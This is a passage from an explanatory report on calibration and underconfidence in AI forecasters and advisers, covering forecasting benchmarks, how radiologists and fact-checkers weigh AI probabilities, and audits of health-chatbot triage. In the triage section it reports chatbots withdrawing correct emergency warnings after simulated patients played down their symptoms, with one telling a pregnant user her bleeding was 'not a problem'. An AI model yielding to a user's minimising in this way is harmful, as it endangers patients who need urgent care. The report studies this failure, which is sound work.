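AIA Labs ran into this problem itself a year later. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same factor to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. That change is small enough to be chance, but it shows no sign of the earlier benefit. Averaging ten runs without any correction improved the score to 0.1417.

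The difference may be that the earlier system extremised an average, while the researchers here extremised single runs. A single run contains random errors, which averaging reduces and extremising magnifies. The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 separately about each event and its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but often didn't, and the correction increased the average squared discrepancy by 61%.

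Training a small model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts on several related questions, together with its reasoning, worked better. It lowered the score to 0.1375, an improvement of 9.3%. With the forecasts alone, the improvement was 2.7%. So for this forecaster, most of the improvement depended on the reasoning, which a formula based only on probabilities can't use.

A single correction can also fail when a model, like Jev, is too cautious on some questions and too bold on others. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted Platt scaling to the forecasts of two systems. An April 2026 version of the paper reports the results on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores better and 50 for someone who always answers 50%:

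| System | No correction | One correction for all questions | Separate adjustment for each source of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main system, with search | 81.0 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Simple baseline, without search | 74.7 | 74.5 | 78.2 |

The single correction helped the main system but not the baseline, because it moderated forecasts that should have stayed extreme. ForecastBench has many questions that call for extreme forecasts, such as whether a swimming record will survive, where the answer is almost always yes. Murphy found that the model tended to be overconfident about questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident about those from DBnomics, an economic database. Any single correction factor would improve one group at the expense of the other. Even the benefit to the main system is uncertain, since a later version of the paper found no statistically clear overall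 gain from calibration.

Some forecasting models are overconfident. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a small model that its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to make forecasts. On open-ended questions about the news, its confidence averaged about 50%, but it was right 37% of the time. When its confidence was 75%, it was right 44% of the time, and when its confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Multiplying its log-odds by √3 would raise the 75% to 87%, about twice its actual accuracy of 44%. These results don't show that the training caused the overconfidence, because the model might have been overconfident beforehand.

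Sarfati and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right. The classifier was no better than the model's stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration error was less than half as large (0.044 compared with 0.093). The internal activity apparently contained the information for a calibrated estimate, but the stated confidence didn't reflect it accurately. Stated confidence could be too low for the same reason, so this approach might also help an underconfident model.

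Whether extremising helps can also depend on how a developer obtains the probability. According to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a model that reasons before it answers "yes" or "no" often gives each word an internal probability close to 0 or 1. Extremising such a number would probably do harm, even if the same model tends to hedge when it writes a percentage.

### Comparing AI with human forecasters

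If a developer extremises an AI's forecasts but not the human forecasts it is compared with, the AI may look better than it is. Before correction, the average of the AIA Forecaster's runs scored slightly worse than the superforecasters' median of 0.1110. After correction, the system scored slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Extremising could also improve the superforecasters' score, though by less than it improved the AI's. Alur and colleagues therefore extremised the superforecasters' forecasts too, and their system still scored better, even when they chose the factor most favourable to the superforecasters.

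Testing on past events creates another problem, because an AI with a search engine may find the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results revealed something about the future. When they set the forecast to 50% for every question that looked badly affected, the Brier score rose by only 0.55%, so leaks don't seem to explain the system's performance.

ForecastBench avoids most of this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the rest from public data such as share prices. Early in 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI entries by 0.017 on the Brier score, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July the lead had gone, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters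 on ForecastBench* reports that the results fit parity better than they fit either side being more accurate. A test of whether the system built by the start-up Cassi was more accurate than superforecasters gave p = 0.41.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

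These results are limited evidence about underconfidence, because the leading systems can see market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants in August 2026 and found that 442 did worse on market questions than the prices they had been shown. None did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, points out in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. An AI that copies a calibrated price will look calibrated, but it may be much more cautious on questions that have no market, such as whether a particular homeowner has a leaking pipe.

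Some signs suggest that newer models need less correction. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it doesn't adjust its forecasts for calibration because current models are already "broadly well-calibrated", which fits with the failure of the √3 factor on GPT-5.1. The kind of caution that Alur and colleagues saw in o3 may be a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

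### What a cautious forecast costs a bettor

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecaster's probabilities. Betting provides a simple way to convert that score into what the user loses.

Suppose an event has an 85% chance of happening, and a market sells two contracts on it. One costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. The other costs 30 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who relies on an AI buys whichever contract looks underpriced.

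If the AI states 85%, she buys the 70-cent contract and gains 15 cents on average. If it states 60%, she thinks that contract is too expensive and that the other one, priced at 30 cents, is worth 40. She buys the other one, which is really worth 15 cents, and loses 15 cents on average. The user loss is 30 cents per contract, because underconfidence made her miss a good bet and take a bad one.

She loses nothing if the first contract costs less than 60 cents, because she would buy it whichever forecast she saw, or if it costs more than 85 cents, because she would buy the other one either way. Her average loss over all prices from zero to $1 is 6.25 cents. This is the square of the 25-point error (0.25² = 0.0625), which is also the amount the error adds to the expected Brier score. So for someone who always buys one of the two contracts and faces every price equally often, a Brier score that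 is 0.01 lower is worth one cent per contract.

By this measure, the AIA Forecaster's improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076 is worth about two thirds of a cent per $1 contract, averaged over many questions, most of which the correction hardly affected. The benefit to a particular user could be much larger or zero, depending on how close her price or action threshold is to the forecast. Real bettors also face prices that other people have already worked hard to get right, so the correction may not make them money.

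The bettor also has to decide how much to stake. Suppose she makes a series of even-money bets and follows the Kelly rule, which is designed to make her money grow fastest in the long run. If she thinks her chance of winning a bet is p, she stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of her money, which is 20% if p is 60% and 70% if p is 85%.

| True chance | Stated chance | Share of money staked | Long-run growth per bet |
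| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 85% | 70% | +31% |
| 85% | 60% | 20% | +13% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | +2% |
| 60% | 85% | 70% | −15% |

After ten typical bets, accurate forecasts would have multiplied her money by 15, and underconfident ones by only about 3.4. Overconfident forecasts would have left her with only a fifth of her money. The Brier score penalises both errors equally, but overconfidence is clearly worse in this case because it makes her risk too much on weak bets.

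### Forecasting with an AI assistant

The bettor uses the AI's number as given, but real people can question it, ignore it or combine it with their own views. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this by giving 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant they could consult as they liked. Some people got GPT-4 with instructions to reason carefully, as superforecasters do, while others got it with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no probabilities.

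Murphy recounts that both versions of GPT-4, one careful and one overconfident, improved people's forecasts by between 24% and 28% over the control group, regardless of how skilled the forecasters were. The careful assistant's advantage became clearer when Schoenegger and colleagues left out one question with unusual results. It then improved accuracy by 41%, compared with 29% for the overconfident one. This analysis was exploratory, and the overconfident assistant also reasoned badly, so we can't attribute the whole gap to its confidence.

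Surprisingly, even the overconfident assistant helped. People may have discounted its forecasts, or its arguments may have been useful even though its numbers were too extreme. The control group's assistant was so cautious that it gave no forecast, and the people who used it did worst. But it was also a weaker model, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of their disadvantage came from the missing forecast. The study also didn't test an assistant that reasoned well but said 60% when it should have said 85%.

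## How clinicians and fact-checkers weigh AI advice

AI advice can lose force when the AI states less confidence than it should, and again when the user gives that stated confidence too little weight. Suppose a patient has even odds of having a disease, and an AI with a = 0.5, like the one that advised the homeowner, has evidence that should multiply those odds by 16. The AI states a probability that multiplies them by only 4. A doctor who gives AI advice half its proper weight then multiplies her own odds by 2. Correcting either the AI or the doctor alone would raise this to 4, and correcting both would raise it to 16.

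User loss covers only the AI's part. To measure the user's part, researchers have to watch people use an AI whose confidence is about right, or at least know how far off its confidence is.

### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They independently varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's probabilities and whether she saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results). Each radiologist worked under all four combinations. The AI had only the X-ray.

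Five chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses, so accuracy here means agreement with their average opinion. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with these conditions from patients without them. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. With the probabilities, the radiologists also took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

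The 78% figure depends on whose judgment sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants instead of the specialists' opinion, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. A clinician who overrules an AI or ignores an alert also isn't necessarily wrong, because they may know something about the patient that the AI doesn't, such as their clinical history.

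The flat average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's number made readings more accurate when it put the risk below 20%, but less accurate when the number was in the middle of the scale. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

### How extra information made readings worse

If an AI's information makes a radiologist do worse, something besides giving it too little weight must have gone wrong. With that mistake alone, she would still move in the right direction, though not far enough, so she would do at least as well as without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for someone who weighs her own evidence correctly.

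To find out what, they fitted an equation to readings of the same X-ray by the same radiologist with and without the AI:

log-odds of final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of own estimate

The AI's evidence is the log-odds of the condition given the AI's number, minus the log-odds in patients generally. If the AI's reading and the radiologist's were independent, a perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and the radiologist's own reading (d = 1). The best-fitting values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. With b at 0.26, AI evidence that should triple a radiologist's estimated odds of the condition raises them by only about a third.

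The equation fitted best on the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's reading as separate evidence, although both readings came from the same image. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the risk at 40%. The AI, which has probably picked up the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Its lower figure is a reason for her to lower her estimate a little. But 30% is also twice the usual rate, so if she treats the AI's reading as separate evidence, she will count the shadow twice and raise her estimate, to 47% with the estimated weights.

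Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by comparing what the AI's number indicated alone with what it added to the radiologist's own view. They measured error as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which averaged about 0.22.

| The AI's number by itself, compared with what it added | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change with perfect use |
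| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same direction, no stronger | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Same direction, stronger | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Opposite direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes average almost exactly zero. Perfect use of the same numbers would have cut the average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This is inconsistent with one rival explanation, that they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis and so report whichever is higher, their own estimate or the AI's.

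The weight of 0.26 is sensitive to how it is calculated. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided estimates for miscalibration before calculating the weights, they got 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. By these figures, radiologists discounted the AI only slightly more than they discounted their own judgment.

Part of the discount may also come from the AI's own probabilities. They averaged about 31% in the largest part of the experiment, while the specialists found the two conditions in about 15% of cases, which suggests that the AI put many healthy patients too close to 50%. The researchers estimated the strength of the AI's evidence from how often the specialists found the condition at each stated probability, rather than from the stated probability itself. If the AI understated how healthy a patient looked, a radiologist who believed its number would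 therefore appear in the researchers' equation to have given it too little weight.

### An AI that makes too many patients look uncertain

Agarwal and colleagues didn't vary the AI's stated confidence, so their experiment can't measure the harm from underconfidence, but it does suggest how that harm would happen.

A radiologist is assessing a patient who has a 5% risk of a condition that 15% of patients have. If the AI states 5% and she gives its advice a weight of 0.26, she lowers her estimate of the odds that the patient has it by 27%. If the AI has a = 0.5, it states 19%. That is above the 15% average, so she raises her estimate of the odds by about 7%, even though the AI had evidence that the patient was healthy.

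An AI like this would move every patient with a risk between about 6% and 20% out of the range where its help improved readings. Those patients may differ from the ones the original AI was uncertain about, who were probably harder to diagnose. A radiologist might overrule a vague number on an easy X-ray. But the AI did harm readings when radiologists were already confident that nothing was wrong, and they are most likely to be that confident about easy, healthy patients.

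Underconfident AI advice could also worsen follow-up decisions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist treated a needless follow-up as half as bad as a missed condition, which implies following up when the risk is above about 33%. A radiologist with that threshold who took the underconfident AI at face value would follow up every case with a true risk above 20%.

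### Fact-checkers with a calibrated AI

Two of the same researchers worked on a second experiment that removes doubt about the accuracy of the AI's probabilities. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without internet access, gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers then sorted the statements into 200 groups by probability and replaced each probability with the share of true statements in its group. So when people saw "70%", about 70% of such statements were true.

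Each person judged 30 statements and learned the correct answer after each one. They could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probability estimates.

They got 73.5% right. Copying the AI would have scored 73.3%, but the near-tie conceals large differences:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People's accuracy | Accuracy from following the AI |
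| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People's own judgment helped a lot when the AI was unsure, but they would have done better to follow the AI whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

In a second stage, the researchers tested several ways of dividing the work, with 2,000 new people:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
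| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, who see one of only three AI probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, people without the AI otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people who see its probability otherwise | 74.9% |

The AI could therefore add six points to what people achieved alone, but people who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves gained only 3.4. They missed more than 40% of the available gain even though the AI was calibrated and they received feedback after every statement. In Li and colleagues' study of city photographs, underconfidence removed about 45% of the gain. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the loss from how people use advice can evidently be as large as the loss from the AI's underconfidence. The two losses can also add up, because the photograph study measured its loss against what people gained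 from a calibrated AI.

The last two rows are nearly equal, so almost all of the AI's value came from the statements it was confident about. An underconfident AI makes those same statements look uncertain. Fine gradations of confidence mattered much less, since people who saw only three values (24%, 57% or 81%) did as well as those who saw the exact probability.

### Overrating oneself or underrating the AI

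The accuracy figures show that people gave the AI too little weight relative to their own views, but they don't show whether people underrated the AI or overrated themselves. Someone who fully trusts the AI but thinks she knows twice as much as she does will reject its advice as often as someone who distrusts it.

To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without the AI's help to estimate how much their own evidence was worth. They then compared this with the answers people gave when they could see the AI's probability. People responded to changes in the AI's probability about as strongly as they should have, but far too strongly to their own evidence. In terms of the radiologists' equation, they gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

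Correcting only people's view of themselves would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, while correcting only their view of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. Their overconfidence was also clear in the raw answers, where 29% of the statements they marked as certainly false were true.

These clinicians and fact-checkers already read the AI's confidence roughly correctly, so having the AI state more confidence would offset one error by introducing another. It might be better to show them how often their own judgments have been right.

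The radiologists seemed to make the opposite mistake. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust advice, while amateurs are open to it but overrate themselves. That is plausible, but the corrected weights of 0.60 and 0.64 make the contrast with radiologists less certain.

### Dermatologists who kept their first answers

Another group of professionals hardly changed their judgments after seeing the AI's. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own.

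The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 24 images (79%), and the dermatologists read at the start that it was about 80% accurate. Its marks always fell between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, equivalent to a stated confidence of 75% to 85%. Its confidence was therefore about right on average, but it wasn't useful for identifying which answers were wrong.

In 1,384 cases, a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist ended with a wrong answer in 82 of those (14%).

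The dermatologists' overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from 64% to 65%. Copying the AI every time would have raised it to 79%, so they achieved roughly a fifteenth of that gain.

The scoring makes the 10% look slightly worse than it is. Küper and colleagues counted a mark between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 after seeing the AI's 80 was not counted as adopting its answer. But the average dermatologist moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's mark, so a more lenient rule wouldn't change the 10% much.

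There were reasons for caution. The researchers chose the AI's five errors at random, without regard to difficulty, so it may have failed on images that any dermatologist would find easy, which would make a sensible person doubt its other answers. The dermatologists also saw only a photograph rather than a patient, were not paid, and got no feedback until the end.

Their stubbornness protected them from some errors. The AI's advice lowered their accuracy by 7 points on images where the AI was wrong and raised it by 3 points where the AI was right. The advice improved accuracy overall only because the AI was right about four times as often as it was wrong.

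Dermatologists who trusted the AI more adopted more of its right answers but also gave up more right answers of their own, so more trust would not obviously have helped them tell right advice from wrong. As a group, they moved their marks slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, which is a weak sign that they could tell the difference. Following the AI more often would still have improved their accuracy, because it was much more accurate than they were.

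Explanations can also increase trust. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and became more confident in their diagnoses, when it explained its diagnoses in their own terms. Higher confidence is useful only when the diagnosis is right, and the Küper results show that trust can rise for good and bad advice alike.

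### Separating the AI's error from the user's

The fact-checkers' accuracy may not directly show how much users lose when an AI is underconfident. People got about 67% right on statements with a probability of 65%, and 79% right on statements with a probability of 81%. From these figures, an AI that states 65% when it should state 81% would seem to lower users' accuracy by 12 points.

This is wrong, because the 67% describes statements of which 65% are true. When the AI understates its confidence, people see "65%" but 81% of the statements are true. Their accuracy then depends on how they handle true and false statements separately:

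accuracy = share true × (share of true statements judged true) + share false × (share of false statements judged false)

Here are two invented groups that would both score 67% when "65%" is accurate:

| | True statements judged true | False statements judged false | Accuracy if 65% are true | Accuracy if 81% are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 75% | 52% | 67% | 71% |
| Second group | 90% | 24% | 67% | 77% |

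If both groups would score 79% when the AI states 81%, the user loss is about 8 points for the first group and 2 for the second. We can't tell from the accuracy curve which group real people resemble.

One could calculate what users lose from underconfident AI advice with the updating rule that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. One would take statements with a warranted probability of 81% and, for each, draw a piece of evidence that a typical user might have. One would then apply the rule to that evidence twice, once with a stated probability of 65% and once with 81%. The difference between the two results would give the user loss.

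They ran a similar calculation for exaggeration. Their designer has the AI state 100% whenever the right figure is 75% or more, and 0% whenever it is 32% or less. She assumes that people will keep responding as before, so she expects accuracy to rise from 73.5% to 74.7%. Once people learn what the numbers mean, accuracy falls to 73.3%, because they can no longer tell a 75% from a 99%. Understatement by a fixed formula would hurt at first, but people could learn to reverse it.

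Such a calculation would also have to include effort, because people work harder when an AI sounds unsure. Without the AI's probability, the fact-checkers spent about 48 seconds on a statement. They spent 7 seconds less when they saw a probability above 75%, but only 1 second less when it was between 25% and 75%. Understating confidence in a true statement could therefore add about 6 seconds of checking, which hardly improved the evidence people gathered. The extra work was more useful for statements that the AI considered very likely false, because when people saw those low probabilities and put in less effort, the accuracy of their own evidence fell by about 3 points.

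The two errors don't simply add up, as an example with the fact-checkers' weights shows. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and a woman has evidence that makes a statement 65% likely to be true. The AI has independent evidence that it is probably false. The table gives her final estimate that the statement is true, so she makes a mistake whenever it is above 50%:

| | AI should state 25% | AI should state 15% |
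| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct weights, calibrated AI | 38% | 25% |
| Correct weights, underconfident AI (a = 0.5) | 52% | 44% |
| Fact-checkers' weights, calibrated AI | 53% | 40% |
| Fact-checkers' weights, underconfident AI (a = 0.5) | 63% | 57% |

When the AI should state 25%, underconfidence misleads a careful user and lowers her chance of being right by 24 points. It doesn't lower that chance for a user with the fact-checkers' weights, because she would have answered wrongly anyway. When the AI should state 15%, the careful user still answers correctly despite the understatement, but the other user is misled and her chance of being right falls by 51 points.

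So a user's overconfidence can either hide or create the harm from an underconfident AI, depending on how strong the AI's evidence is. A developer who tests a correction to the AI's underconfidence only on people who overrate themselves may see no benefit when the evidence is moderately strong and a large benefit when it is very strong. Correcting the AI and correcting the user may also each look useless when tried separately, as they would in the 25% column.

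### Letting the AI decide the clear cases

If people use an AI's confident advice badly, an organisation can stop asking them about the cases where the AI is confident. In both experiments by Agarwal and his co-authors, the best arrangement left those cases to the AI and gave most of the others to people.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, Agarwal and colleagues weighed the cost of a missed diagnosis against the cost of a radiologist's reading, about $10. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability, although a perfect reasoner would nearly always want to see it. Radiologists may improve with training, which would change the best division of work.

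Hospitals often can't let an AI decide cases on its own, since doctors must make the final decision for legal and ethical reasons. Where this is possible, underconfidence also wastes people's time. Under the fact-checking policy, the AI decides when the probability it gives is below 33% or above 69%. If a developer applied those limits to an uncorrected AI with a = 0.5, the AI would decide only when the true probability was below about 20% or above 83%. People would have to judge all the statements in between, including many that the AI would have judged better, and would spend most of a minute on each. The developer could avoid this by calibrating the AI first, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

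## Audits of health triage and records of clinical alerts

The fact-checkers and radiologists in those experiments saw the AI's probability, but people who ask a chatbot about a symptom usually get advice on what to do without a probability. This advice is a form of triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, such as telling someone having a heart attack to book an appointment. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than the patient needs.

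Over-triage alone does not show that an AI is underconfident. The AI may be right to send people to hospital who turn out to be healthy, just as the homeowner should call a plumber about a 15% risk of a leak. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless visit, patients with an 8% risk of an emergency should go, although 92 in every 100 of them will not have needed to.

Most audits compare the chatbot's advice with the level of urgency that doctors chose for the same written case, without following patients to see what happens. In choosing that level, the doctors have already weighed the harm of each possible error. A chatbot that is more cautious than the doctors may overestimate the risk, or it may estimate the same risk but give more weight to missed emergencies. To find out which, researchers need the chatbot's probability of an emergency for each patient, how often patients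 with that probability have emergencies, and the harm from each kind of error.

The harm from triage errors varies from place to place. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for Nigerian primary care, scores the same decisions under three sets of penalties. One set has a penalty of 50 for a missed emergency and a small penalty for a needless referral. Another, for areas where hospitals are nearly full, has a penalty of 8 for a needless referral. Advice that is sensible in one district can therefore be over-triage in another.

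### A chatbot that erred in both directions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the first independent safety test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases, and three doctors used medical guidelines to decide how urgent each one was. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team ran each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race, access to insurance and whether someone played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

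It under-triaged 51.6% of the clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases suited to home care. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites both figures as evidence of poor calibration. Calibration here refers to the urgency of the advice, not to stated probabilities.

ChatGPT Health seems to have pulled both emergencies and mild cases towards the middle of the triage scale, whereas a chatbot that was simply too cautious would have over-triaged many patients but missed few emergencies. This pattern resembles underconfidence, but it would also fit a chatbot with accurate probabilities that treats a doctor's appointment as a compromise that does little harm when wrong. The test asked for the chatbot's confidence in its recommendation, but not its confidence that the patient had an emergency.

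### Probabilities for the same patients

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three reasoning settings. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department.

In the original test, ChatGPT Health had sent about 48% of the clear emergencies and about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. Three stronger models sent 94–100% of the emergencies and 12–28% of the others. Given the 10% figure, most of ChatGPT Health's over-triage was probably advice to see a doctor rather than to go to the emergency department.

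All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used, were good at telling emergencies from other cases, with AUROCs of at least 0.95. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the under-triage therefore probably came from how the chatbot turned its estimates into advice, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

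This can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5-mini's probabilities could identify more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same 10% false alarm rate. The researchers also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, because the version in the original study was no longer available.

Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, and the weaker models' fell within a narrow range. A model that separates emergencies from other cases so well could justifiably give probabilities much closer to 0% and 100%, so the narrow range looks like underconfidence. This audit comes closer to measuring underconfidence than the other triage audits do, but its clear emergencies came from only four cases.

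### How far the answer format explains the failures

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues replied that the format of the original test had caused the failures, rather than a lack of ability in the models. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. After a second experiment gave more mixed results, they softened their claim and retitled their paper *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

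Their first experiment strongly supported the reply. They gave five models an asthma case that called for emergency care. Three of the models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. The other two recommended it every time in both formats.

The second experiment used the original cases, six models and four formats. This table shows how often the models under-triaged the four clear emergencies:

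| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

This time, the models had fewer measured failures when they were forced to choose a letter. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had advised the patient to see someone the same day, but the scale had no same-day level, so AI judges classed these answers as "within 24–48 hours". One case described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The models typically told this patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check.

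The reply weakens the 51.6% figure, which represents 33 of 64 answers about four cases of asthma or ketoacidosis. Of those 33 answers, 28 were about asthma, and a doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. We therefore shouldn't read 51.6% as the share of all emergencies that the tool would miss. According to Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes.

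But the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to it. Their analysis of the emergencies also doesn't explain why ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of the home-care cases. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, on the same benchmark. OpenEvidence did much better, under-triaging 12.5% of the emergencies.

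Some failures also had a cause unrelated to format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models every version of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases that described only symptoms and history. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 versions. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 13 of the 16 ordinary versions, but in only 3 of the 16 that included a cue such as someone playing down the symptoms.

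OpenAI said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to the medical magazine Pulse. A real conversation might well help. In the second experiment, 60% of the free-text answers to rewritten cases made urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient, but the test ended before the patient could answer.

A chatbot's advice can also get worse as a conversation continues. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp with simulated patients, some of whom played down their symptoms. The chatbots recognised the emergencies at first, but then withdrew correct warnings even though the patients had given no new medical information. One agreed with a pregnant user that her bleeding was "not a problem". The study came from a company that sells this kind of testing. A test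 with a single message would miss this failure because it appears only later in the conversation.

### Answers with an unclear next step

Even a medically correct answer can leave a patient unsure what to do. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down, sip water and eat something light. It then said to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe or came with any of a dozen other signs, listed some common causes, and ended with several questions. Hua and colleagues thought it should have asked those questions next, with brief safety advice, and that a dizzy person might not find them at the end.

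CARE-Bench is a set of 500 cases in which a patient reveals information over one to three messages. After each message, the right response is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care. The study tested 11 models on their responses to 269 of these messages.

The models asked for more information in only 19.0% of the cases where that was the right step. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment without enough information.

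With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in only 9.8% of the cases that needed it, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases where the right step was self-care or a question. Gemini Pro recommended professional care in only 14.6% of those cases, but it failed to recommend it in 63.7% of the cases that needed it.

The answer about dizziness is hard to fault because it covers nearly every possibility, but this also makes it less useful, since the user has to do most of the triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see conditional answers more favourably, as a reasonable first step in a conversation. Both views make sense, because someone with diabetes and a ketone meter can follow "go to hospital if your ketones are high", while someone who feels faint may struggle to check a dozen symptoms.

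Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify the answers, and human reviewers checked a sample, but they didn't test whether patients misunderstood the answers. Their 300-token limit may also have cut off some longer answers before the main advice, which may have affected about 9% of the results.

### Cautious advice with high confidence

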